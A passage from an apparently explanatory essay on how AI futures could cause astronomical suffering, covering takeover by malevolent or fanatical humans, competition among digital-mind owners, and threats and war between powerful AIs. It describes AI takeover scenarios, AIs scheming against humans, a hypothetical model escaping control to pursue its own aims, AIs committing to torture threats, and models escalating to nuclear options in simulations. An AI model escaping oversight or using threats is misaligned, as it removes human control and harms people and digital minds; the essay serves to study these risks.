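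The commenters also disagreed about what a human ruler would want. One thought that once people have food and safety, they mostly want others to love, respect or fear them, which is impossible if everyone is dead. Another replied that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, so an uncaring dictator might replace the whole population. This commenter found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had faced no practical limits.

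A ruler who needs other people may pose a greater risk of suffering than one who does not. A ruler who replaced everyone with contented AI companions would commit an enormous crime but might cause little suffering afterward, whereas one who wanted people to cower in fear would have to keep them alive. Another commenter said that extinction caused by AI could be preferable to rule by humans willing to inflict severe suffering.

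Another argument was that even a terrible dictator would probably care only about what happened nearby, so most of the universe could be quite good, with conditions getting worse closer to the dictator. One objection was that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a selfish ruler might convert distant matter into stored energy to live longer. Even a dictator who cared only about what happened nearby could cause an s-risk, because the Sun alone could power enough digital minds for one.

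One commenter who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that people there had often discussed human and AI takeover, and that various people who considered the question had concluded that human takeover was probably better overall in expectation. This was a personal recollection, not the charity's official view. Vinding writes in *Thoughts on AI pause* that no clear consensus has emerged on whether a future under human control would contain less suffering.

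### Malevolent rulers

The most detailed work on cruel rulers is Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They add sadism to the dark triad and call people malevolent if they clearly have high levels of some of these four traits. The traits tend to occur together and seem fairly stable over a person's life.

Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and had their relatives watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged and, according to his minister Albert Speer, had a film of their deaths shown over and over. Some of this cruelty helped the dictators stay in power by frightening opponents, but watching the same executions repeatedly served no practical purpose. A ruler who enjoyed cruelty would still enjoy it with no opponents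 left.

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are more likely to seek power, and perhaps to win it when political instability favors those willing to betray and kill. They are also hard to recognize. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, and Churchill said that he was not making the same mistake with Stalin. Psychologists mostly measure dark traits with interviews and questionnaires, in which a clever person can lie. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that people can't fake, so that governments and companies can screen candidates for powerful positions.

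Three dictators are weak evidence that personality causes atrocities. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, that power may make people worse, and that extremist ideologies have probably mattered more than personality. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm, which suggests that the individual matters too. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders increase broader risks such as war and arms races.

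Althaus and Baumann are more definite about a permanent dictatorship. They see a significant s-risk if someone like Hitler or Stalin had an aligned AI and could live forever by uploading their mind, because nobody would be left to restrain their sadism. Althaus and Baumann give no probability.

Sadism alone might not lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone who enjoys watching a prisoner suffer may get little extra pleasure from a billionth prisoner they will never see. A sadistic ruler with a few thousand victims would not cause an s-risk unless they wanted the number of victims to keep growing or the torture to continue for an extremely long time. A desire for revenge could last longer than the pleasure of watching people suffer, particularly if the ruler believed that justice required revenge.

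### Fanatics and eternal punishment

Some fanatics believe that a large part of humanity deserves to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Fanatics need not be malevolent, since many act from sincere moral conviction and will die for their cause. But the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits.

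The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800 and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical groups and governments. It excludes accidental famines and epidemics because its subject is what people do when they intend harm. The classifications involve many judgments, and most atrocities had several causes. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of suffering. North Korea has killed far fewer people in recent decades than Stalin did, but most of its 26 million people live in misery.

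To see how many people might want eternal punishment, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted someone as a serious concern only if the person gave three consistent answers. The person had to agree that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

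The share of participants who met all three conditions was 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreement with creating hell correlated weakly with sadism (0.25) and with measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

These figures probably overstate how many people would create a hell. The questions were abstract, the participants came from online samples, and many gave inconsistent answers. People may say that a murderer should burn forever but be unwilling to inflict that suffering for even a day. Still, the survey makes it hard to assume that almost nobody wants a hell.

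Eternal punishment could be an s-risk even without digital minds. If a ruler condemned 1% of the world's 8 billion people and an AI kept them alive in agony for a billion years, they would endure a total of 8 × 10^16 years of torment. That is more than 20,000 times as long as all human lives so far combined, which total about 3 × 10^12 years (roughly 10^11 people living an average of about thirty years each).

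According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed building a hell. Christianity and Islam both leave that judgment to God, and most believers would regard a human imitation as blasphemy. The essay presents confused or dishonest interpretations as a greater concern. An AI too eager to please might also make a ruler's scriptures come true without being explicitly told to, creating a heaven for believers and then a hell because the ruler expected one. A secular ruler could do something similar to "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries".

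*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that malevolence and fanaticism may survive careful thought, because a sadist enjoys others' pain and a fanatic may sincerely think it is good. A fanatic may also refuse to reconsider. So although a wise AI adviser might persuade some rulers to show mercy, it may fail with sadists and fanatics. Althaus notes that Holden Karnofsky has also warned against assuming that someone with really bad values who controls an aligned AI will end up nice.

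The fanaticism essay concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse aligned AI, rather than from misaligned AI. This conclusion is about how bad the outcome could be. According to the essay, fanatics are unlikely to win. In its assessment, only three authoritarian governments seem clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, and together they control about 0.5% of the world's economic output. Dogmatism also makes it harder to do science and find allies. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists, and the essay attributes the country's failure to build a nuclear weapon partly to the rejection of "Jewish physics".

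Fanatics have nevertheless gained power quickly in the past. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, and most fanatical rulers seem to have come to power by leading coups or revolutions. The essay estimates, mostly from surveys about support for violence, that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views, but says that the number depends heavily on which views count as fanatical. A coup using AI might require only a few of these people.

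### Two separate probabilities

The risk from this future depends on how likely a takeover is and on what kind of person succeeds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one person or a small group takes over permanently. If the rulers were no more vengeful than the people in the survey, 11–25% of them would favor eternal punishment. If one in ten of those carried it out, the risk of astronomical suffering given a takeover would be between 1.1% and 2.5%. Including the chance of a takeover, the risk from this route would be between about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 800.

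The 5% and the one in ten are invented, and the survey may not represent the people who would seize power. They could be much crueler than average, or they could be selfish but have no interest in punishing anyone. If a misaligned AI is ten times as likely as a human to take over, astronomical suffering must be ten times as likely under the human as under the AI for the two to contribute equally to the overall risk. Even if their contributions were equal, the human future could involve far more suffering if the ruler deliberately tried to make it as intense as possible.

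Better security at AI companies and rules that prevent one person from controlling a powerful model would make a takeover less likely. They might also lead to better rulers if a takeover did happen, since an elected government that gained too much power would probably be less dangerous than someone who had stolen an AI. The LessWrong commenter who raised the problem of theft pointed out that even with good security, the AIs that took over would be ones willing to scheme against humans.

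Developers could also reduce the conditional risk by building AI that refuses to help with coups or torture, whoever gives the order. The same commenter thought that a Claude model that escaped to save animals would leave humanity better off than a typical power-hungry person with an obedient superintelligence. But an AI that can refuse a tyrant might also refuse people trying to correct its mistakes. A narrower rule against coups and torture would leave the AI more open to correction, but a thief with the model's files could try to remove the rule, and the experiments on malicious personas suggest that a little further training might be enough.

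## Many AIs and owners in economic competition

If nobody takes over, no single ruler or AI decides how much suffering the future contains. Companies, governments, rich individuals and AIs with their own property might coexist peacefully for a long time and trade with each other. Few of them would want anyone to suffer, but competition would reward whoever got the most work done for the least money. If digital minds that suffer were slightly cheaper than ones that don't, suffering could spread even though almost nobody liked it, as it did in factory farming.

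### Why less generous owners end up with more

Owners differ in how much they spend on welfare, whether their own or their workers'. Money spent on welfare can't be spent on new machines, so owners who spend more on it grow their wealth more slowly. If owners keep their values and pass them on to whatever they create, those who spend less on welfare gradually come to own a larger share of the world. Bostrom (2004) made this argument about uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, but it applies to any owner whose wealth can grow. Digital minds could pass on their values more faithfully than people do, because a copy is identical to the original. They could also multiply quickly, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days.

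Suppose that one owner reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while another spends a little on its workers' welfare and grows by 4%. If they start out equal, the humane owner's share of their combined wealth after t years is

1.04^t / (1.04^t + 1.05^t)

The humane owner's share is 28% after a century and 0.8% after five centuries. A head start only delays this decline. A humane owner who began with 99% of everything would fall behind after about 480 years, or after about 67 years if the growth rates were 40% and 50%.

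The humane owner never becomes poorer in this example, and after a century is about fifty times as rich as at the start. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat from one in which the slower growers lose everything and die out. He considers both disastrous because the faster growers use up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile. The amount of suffering depends mainly on the size of the other owner's workforce, which can become enormous whether or not the humane owner survives.

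However, an owner that cares about welfare could reinvest everything until the competitors had claimed all the space and matter within reach, and only then start spending. It would not fall behind, but the workers who produced the growth would get nothing, and the owner would have to keep the same values throughout. Bostrom uses the selection argument to undermine the belief that evolution will lead to good outcomes if people leave it alone, not to predict what will happen.

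### Pain, contentment or no feeling at all

Bostrom describes two futures that unrestricted competition might produce, which could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. In one, uploads buy more and more of their thinking from specialized modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, until no conscious minds remain. Bostrom calls this a catastrophe because nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth, though there would also be no suffering. In the other, the workers stay conscious but do drab, repetitive work without a break, because love, art and play no longer help anyone compete. He considers whether play might survive as a way of showing off one's abilities, but suspects that an audit would prove them more efficiently.

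The economist Robin Hanson developed the most detailed picture of such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). Ems are emulations of particular human brains. Once an employer can copy a good worker for the price of a computer, it has little reason to pay any worker more than that. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson expects wages to fall to about the cost of the hardware that runs an em, provided that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they don't organize to avoid competing with each other. According to a summary of the book, ems work most of the time, and most are temporary copies that exist only for a short task.

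Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em," even though they live near subsistence. An em's wage pays for hardware rather than food, and ems mostly live in virtual reality, so a poor em need not be hungry, cold or ill. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor described most ems in the book as fairly comfortable, and a commenter there guessed that they typically live about 10% above subsistence. Hanson also points out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. According to a review for the Future of Life Institute, he adds that people in the past would have been as horrified by our lives as we are by the lives of ems.

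These historical comparisons show that we may misjudge unfamiliar lives, but they don't show that those lives are good. A better reason for hope is that employers would choose whom to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asked why they wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics who are content to serve without complaint. He meant this as a criticism, since such ems would be much less like ordinary people than the ones Hanson describes, but choosing such people would also make suffering less likely. A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias argued that the best creative work comes from people who want to do it, not from people under threat of torture.

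It is less clear whether this would protect AIs that are not copies of people. An employer who copied a contented human workaholic would know roughly how the copy would feel about its work. A trained AI's behavior may not reveal how it feels, and a worker owned by a company can't leave for a better job.

Caviola and Saad asked experts to rate the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one is created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer among the 52 who responded was 5, and 20% expected welfare to be negative. Optimists suggested that happier minds may be more productive, stable or marketable. Pessimists mentioned dull tasks, painful training and designers who care only about usefulness. The median expert expected companies to produce 65% of digital minds, so commercial pressure would affect most of them.

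Whether competition favors AI workers that suffer depends on how feelings affect their cost and performance, which nobody has measured. If feelings add expense without improving the work, competition removes them. If feelings help but pleasure works as well as pain, competition favors neither, and a slight preference among customers or engineers could decide which is used. Suffering is most likely to spread if pain makes a worker cheaper or better, and even then it matters whether the advantage is 50% or a hundredth of a percent. The effect could also vary by job. For example, fear might help an AI guard a machine but hinder it in designing one.

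Competition might also leave very few designs in use. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated a labor market and reports that letting one AI agent do several jobs at once strengthened the tendency for a few winners to take most of the work. The paper describes its simulation as a simplified testbed that does not predict real markets. If something similar happened with digital minds, the welfare of most digital workers would depend on a few popular designs, and a flaw that caused suffering in one design could exist in billions of copies.

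### Gradual disempowerment

People who object to cruelty might also lose the power to do anything about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the world even if no AI seizes it. Governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, this reason weakens, and anyone who keeps humans in charge on principle falls behind competitors who don't. The rules that protect human workers, such as limits on hours, also don't apply to AI, which makes replacing people even more attractive.

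The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power and wealth keeps shrinking even though they may be richer than today, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI able to do any human job could push wages below what people need to live, even though wages have risen through two centuries of automation. People with savings or pensions might still live well if others continued to respect their property.

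Eight billion poor people would be terrible but would fall far short of an s-risk. Human disempowerment matters for astronomical suffering mainly because people might be the only ones willing to pay for digital workers' welfare. But it could also reduce the risk in some ways, since people might want cruel entertainment that AIs have no interest in.

### Why no single owner can stop it

An owner who refuses to use workers that suffer can prevent suffering only in their own workforce. If refusing is expensive, the owner loses customers to others who do use such workers, and the total amount of suffering may hardly change. Bostrom makes the same point about states. A country could tax and regulate its economy to protect the way of life it values, but countries that cared only about output would then outgrow it. A government that foresaw this might give up the policy long before the country fell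 behind.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that ordinary labor markets have this structure, because no firm or government can improve workers' welfare alone without falling behind. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week within a century. Productivity has risen enormously since then, but most people with full-time jobs still work more than twice as long. The paper attributes this to competition, but that is only part of the explanation, since many people choose longer hours to earn more, and hours in rich countries have fallen a great deal since the nineteenth century.

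Even owners who all care about welfare may not pay for it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model where several AIs care about humans to different degrees. When one AI gives resources to humans, every other AI that cares about them benefits too, so each prefers to let the others give. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if all those that care more have already given everything they have. Competition can help humans when AIs want something humans supply, because the AIs bid up its price. But if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share falls to a low level in finite time. The model is about humans, but digital workers would face the same free-riding and would have less to sell if their owners already controlled their labor.

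### Law, treaties and trade

A rule that applies to every owner keeps those who use painless workers from falling behind. If painless workers cost 1% more and every owner has to use them, all the owners grow slightly more slowly and none gains on the others. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to an outright ban because they allow an unwelcome technology where it is most useful. A tax on painful designs would only have to exceed what they save, so if they saved 1%, a 2% tax would make painless designs more profitable.

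States have made such rules while continuing to compete. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricted trade in them with countries that refused to join, which made staying out less attractive. A treaty on digital labor could similarly restrict trade with owners who used workers that feel pain. It would be much harder to enforce, because no instrument detects pain in a computer, whereas chemists can measure ozone-damaging chemicals in the air. Inspectors might have to approve a short list of designs that researchers considered safe, and competitors would have a strong incentive to argue that their own designs belonged on it.

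The other approach is moral trade, in which owners who care about digital minds pay the others to use painless workers. Suppose that the owners who care have 10% of the world's income, and that using painless workers everywhere would cost 1% of the world's income. Paying for this would take a tenth of their income. Many people would consider that affordable, but it would slow the growth of their income and not everyone else's, so their share would shrink. Once it had dropped to 5%, the same arrangement would take a fifth of their income.

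They would therefore do better to buy permanent commitments early, while they were still rich. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to bind themselves to an alliance forever and prove it by letting others inspect them. If that works, a humane minority could trade its support on another issue for lasting rules about workers. But if those rules were based on a mistaken theory of which minds feel pain, no one could correct them later.

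Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep evolution under control in the long run, though this could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that includes a way of enforcing itself. This complicates any comparison of futures, because if competitors agree on rules that none of them can break, they have formed a singleton and the world is no longer multipolar. The futures that stay multipolar are those where coordination failed or never went that far, so they can look worse than the period of competition that led to them.

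Divided power also limits the damage that any one cruel owner can do, but it can make an s-risk more likely. Suppose each possible owner has a 5% chance of wanting to torture digital minds. With a single ruler, there is a 5% chance that the whole world is used for this. With twenty independent owners who hold equal shares, the expected share of the world used for torture is still 5%, but the chance that at least one owner is cruel is 64%. Since one star could power enough minds for an s-risk, dividing the world makes an s-risk more likely in this example, though it makes the worst case much smaller. Division reduces expected suffering only if the other owners restrain the cruel one, or if the people who become sole rulers are more likely than average to be cruel.

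### AI development in late 2026

AI development is currently quite multipolar. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that models from four companies were within five points of each other on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

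Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 it was 93 days behind the best public closed models, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score that much earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

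These figures compare only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Having a good model also doesn't give everyone equal power, since an owner with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Open-weight models also depend on companies continuing to give away models that are very expensive to train. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

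A three-month lead may matter little now, but it could matter much more if AI came to do most AI research. If a company's research capacity then doubled every month, a three-month lead would give it eight times the capacity of its nearest rival, which could be enough to turn a close race into a takeover. But the gap could close if progress slowed or rivals kept stealing and copying each other's work.

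Even a long period of balanced competition might not decide what gets locked in. Tomasik argues that competition, unlike a singleton, is unstable, so one faction may eventually win or the factions may reach a lasting agreement. He adds that if the factions still want different things, their agreement could break down and their rivalry might no longer be peaceful.

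## Powerful AIs that threaten or fight each other

Rival AIs could go to war over resources, or one could demand concessions by threatening to do something terrible. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk regard such conflict as one of the most important ways that AI could cause astronomical suffering. They have suggested that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. This ranking takes into account both how likely the suffering is and how much there would be, but they give no figures for either. The ranking has shaped the charity's research, which, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), is mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AIs.

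DiGiovanni points out that conflict can give AIs with ordinary goals a tactical reason to do things their rivals hate. An AI that uses suffering to pressure someone has a reason to make the suffering as bad as possible.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research program for preventing such conflicts, drawing on game theory, international relations and machine learning. The basic puzzle is why intelligent agents would fight at all. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines a conflict as costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. Wars usually fit this definition, since the two sides could have agreed at the outset to the division the war eventually produced and avoided the destruction.

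### When a deal beats a war

The standard explanation of war between rational opponents goes back to a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, and DiGiovanni expects it to apply to AIs too. Suppose two AIs dispute a prize worth 100, such as control of a group of stars, and a war would cost each of them 10. If an AI thinks it would win with probability p, it expects a war to be worth

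100p − 10

If both sides expect even odds of winning, war is worth 40 to each. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting. That range is 20 wide because the two sides would lose 20 in total by fighting.

Now suppose that each expects to win 70% of the time. War then seems worth 60 to each, so neither will accept less, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. They can't both be right, but both could be reasoning well, because wars between advanced AIs would have no precedents and the two sides might have different evidence. In this example, a deal exists as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 120%. If each expected to win 60% of the time, only an even split would work.

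AIs can reach a deal more easily when war would be more destructive. If each side would lose 25 by fighting, two AIs that each expected to win 70% of the time would each accept 45 or more, so they could settle. The prospect of astronomical suffering could therefore make conflict between AIs rarer but much worse when it happens, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

### Secrets, promises and hasty commitments

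War can also break out when nobody is overconfident. Suppose two AIs are dividing something worth 100, and the first makes a single offer to the second. The second AI is either weak, with a 30% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70% chance, and only it knows which. It would accept 20 if weak and 60 if strong. If the first AI offers 60, it always avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the opponent is weak, but when the opponent is strong it ends up in a war worth only 20 to it. If both kinds of opponent are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so a rational AI would choose the low offer and accept an even chance of war.

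A strong opponent would like to reveal its strength, but a weak one would also claim to be strong, so the strong one needs proof. AIs might be better than governments at providing that proof because they could let a rival inspect their code. But an inspection could also show the rival how to attack, and reading a neural network's intentions from its code is still very difficult.

Two AIs may be unable to trust each other's promises even if neither has any secrets. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. They are equally strong today, so war now is worth 40 to each, but one is growing so fast that next year the other would have only a 20% chance of winning. The rising AI could then expect 70 from a war, so it would never leave its rival more than 30. The declining AI does better by attacking immediately, unless the rising one can bind itself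 to keep leaving it at least 40 after becoming strong enough to refuse. The problem would be especially serious if AI research sped up so much that a few months' lead became overwhelming superiority.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs may be able to make promises that others can check. For example, an AI could hand a decision to a smaller agent and let its rivals audit the agent's instructions. This would solve the problem of the rising AI, but it could create another problem. Suppose two AIs each program a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may discover too late that they have locked in demands that add up to 120%.

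Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it clashed with the other side's. But a rival that knew this could demand more and wait for it to back down, so each may prefer a commitment without exceptions. Early AIs or their human owners are the most likely to make the mistake of committing this way, and they may bind their successors before anyone understands the consequences.

### Spite

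An AI is spiteful if it values a rival's losses for their own sake. Suppose each AI's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus s times its rival's payoff. In the example with even odds and war costs of 10, an AI will then accept a peaceful share only if it is at least

(40 + 60s) / (1 + s)

An AI with no spite will accept a minimum of 40. The minimum rises to about 47 if it cares half as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains, and to 50 if it cares equally about both. If two equally spiteful AIs care more about each other's losses than about their own gains, no split satisfies both, even though they agree on the odds and have no secrets. Milder spite makes other problems worse. For example, if both AIs slightly overestimate their chances of winning, at 55%, they can still make a deal if neither is spiteful, but not if each cares half as much about its rival's losses as about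 its own gains.

Training could produce spite by accident. In a game with a fixed total to divide, every point the opponent loses is a point gained, so training rewards an AI that wants its opponent to lose just as much as an AI that wants to win. The Center on Long-Term Risk studied whether reinforcement learning on these games makes models spiteful in other settings, but it had not published the results by the end of 2025. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI could also pick up vengefulness by imitating human writing, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to do in 2023.

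The closest published experiment concerns selfishness. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn as much as possible against a cooperative partner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The model learned to betray its partner. It also became more selfish in tests it had not trained on, including one where a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. This is less worrying than evidence of spite would be, because a selfish AI can still settle a dispute when war would be destructive. But it shows that training on a narrow strategic game can change how a model treats others more generally.

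Removing spite could make AIs worse at deterring attacks, since an AI that never retaliated would be an easy victim. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* asks which policies of punishment would deter attacks without encouraging vengefulness. It also warns that misaligned competitors may offer worse deals to aligned AIs that seem less spiteful, and it rates reducing spite as only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

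### Why caring about suffering attracts threats

A war between AIs might destroy factories and computers without hurting anyone. Threats are more directly connected to suffering, because a threat only works if it involves something the target wants to avoid. An AI that cares about suffering, or that serves people who do, can be influenced by threats to torture digital minds, which gives others a reason to make them. To influence a paperclip maximizer, a rival would have to threaten its paperclips, and destroying them wouldn't hurt anyone.

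The paperclip maximizer could still threaten to cause suffering to influence an AI that cares about preventing it. If both AIs were indifferent to suffering, neither would have a reason to torture anyone to influence the other. In a multipolar world, aligning some AIs but not others could therefore produce more suffering than aligning none, though nobody has estimated how likely that is.

An AI that controlled many stars could carry out such a threat with a small fraction of its resources, because one star could power enough digital minds for an s-risk.

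However, a threat causes this suffering only if someone carries it out. If the target gives in, it loses whatever the threatener demanded, but nobody is tortured. Unlike a sadistic ruler, who would enjoy the suffering, a threatener would rather not carry out the threat, because by then it has failed to get what it wanted and would only be wasting resources. It may still do so if it committed itself in advance to make the threat believable.

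Suppose that a threatener wants a prize of 100, that carrying out the threat would cost it 10, and that it has bound itself to do so after any refusal. If the target gives in with probability q, the threat is worth

100q − 10(1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If the threatener knows how often the target refuses and threatens only when it pays, the results are as follows:

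| How often the target refuses | Expected gain from a threat | Threats carried out per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 45 | 50 |
| 90% | 1 | 90 |
| 95% | −4.5 | 0, because nobody makes them |

The worst policy here is to refuse almost often enough to make threats unprofitable. If the threatener lost only 1 by carrying out the threat, a target would have to refuse more than 99% of the time to discourage it. Always giving in also prevents the suffering, but it gives whatever they demand to anyone willing to make a threat, including AIs that might use what they gain to cause more suffering.

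### Would smarter agents avoid all this?

Judging by the table, never giving in seems to be the better policy, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might adopt it. If everyone knew the AI would never yield, threatening it would be pointless. But a threatener could commit to carrying out its threats whatever the target's policy is, hoping the target will back down. Each side then has a reason to commit first, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which one gives way.

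A more general reply is that AIs clever enough to fight a terrible war should be clever enough to avoid one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that this fails only if there is no outcome that all the AIs prefer to conflict, as with two very spiteful ones, or if the abilities that let them fight don't also let them make peace. Greater intelligence should help prevent wars that would result from mistakes, such as both sides overestimating their chances. It helps less when an AI's best strategy is to hide its strength, and it can't undo a permanent commitment made by a less intelligent predecessor.

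*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues from examples in nature that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. This is a reasonable guide to most encounters. But the risk of astronomical suffering depends mostly on the rare exceptions, and nature is a weaker guide to those because AIs, unlike animals, might be able to bind their successors to carry out a threat.

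Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI could also have a reason to change its own goals, in order to bargain better or resist blackmail, if others could at least partly observe those goals. To protect itself from threats of torture, an AI that cared about suffering might stop caring, but it would then be indifferent to the suffering of its own workers. An AI might also make itself more vengeful, because a reputation for revenge discourages attacks. This argument conflicts with the usual expectation that AIs will keep their goals fixed. Whether the pressure to change goals would be stronger than the pressure to keep them depends on how often an AI has to deal with rivals that can see its goals.

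Tests of present-day models give little support to the idea that better reasoning increases cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without training in step-by-step reasoning on six economic games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish norm violations. The implications for conflict are mixed, because less punishment could mean fewer harmful acts of revenge.

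Models from different companies also behave differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. The models behaved similarly when they had to compete or coordinate but differed in how much they cooperated. If these differences persisted in more powerful AIs, the outcome of a dispute between them could depend on which companies had built them.

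### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead imaginary nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

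Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, threats and strikes, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The models' restraint also depended on the situation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne can't attribute this entirely to the deadlines, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. Both times, GPT-5.2's own choice was already so drastic that a small error led to all-out war.

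The results look less alarming in a larger study with a simpler design. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

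Almost all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Each scenario ended after one answer, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have carried out their threats.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each model each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that recommends a threat in one run and restraint in another doesn't have a settled policy toward threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which suggests that the models were partly predicting how each country would behave.

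These experiments are very weak evidence about conflict between superintelligent agents. The models were playing characters in a story, had nothing of their own to lose, and couldn't make binding commitments or inspect an opponent's code. Payne's games always produced a winner, which may have made concessions less attractive than in a real crisis. No model in either study could threaten to create suffering minds. Newer models are also more capable than those tested. The results are mainly a reason not to assume that AI systems will avoid escalation by default, especially if people let them run a crisis without supervision.

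### Surrogate goals

If some AIs will carry out threats whatever anyone does, one option is to change what they threaten. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has given his AI agent an additional "surrogate goal" of preventing Alice from burning her own money. The agent cares exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.

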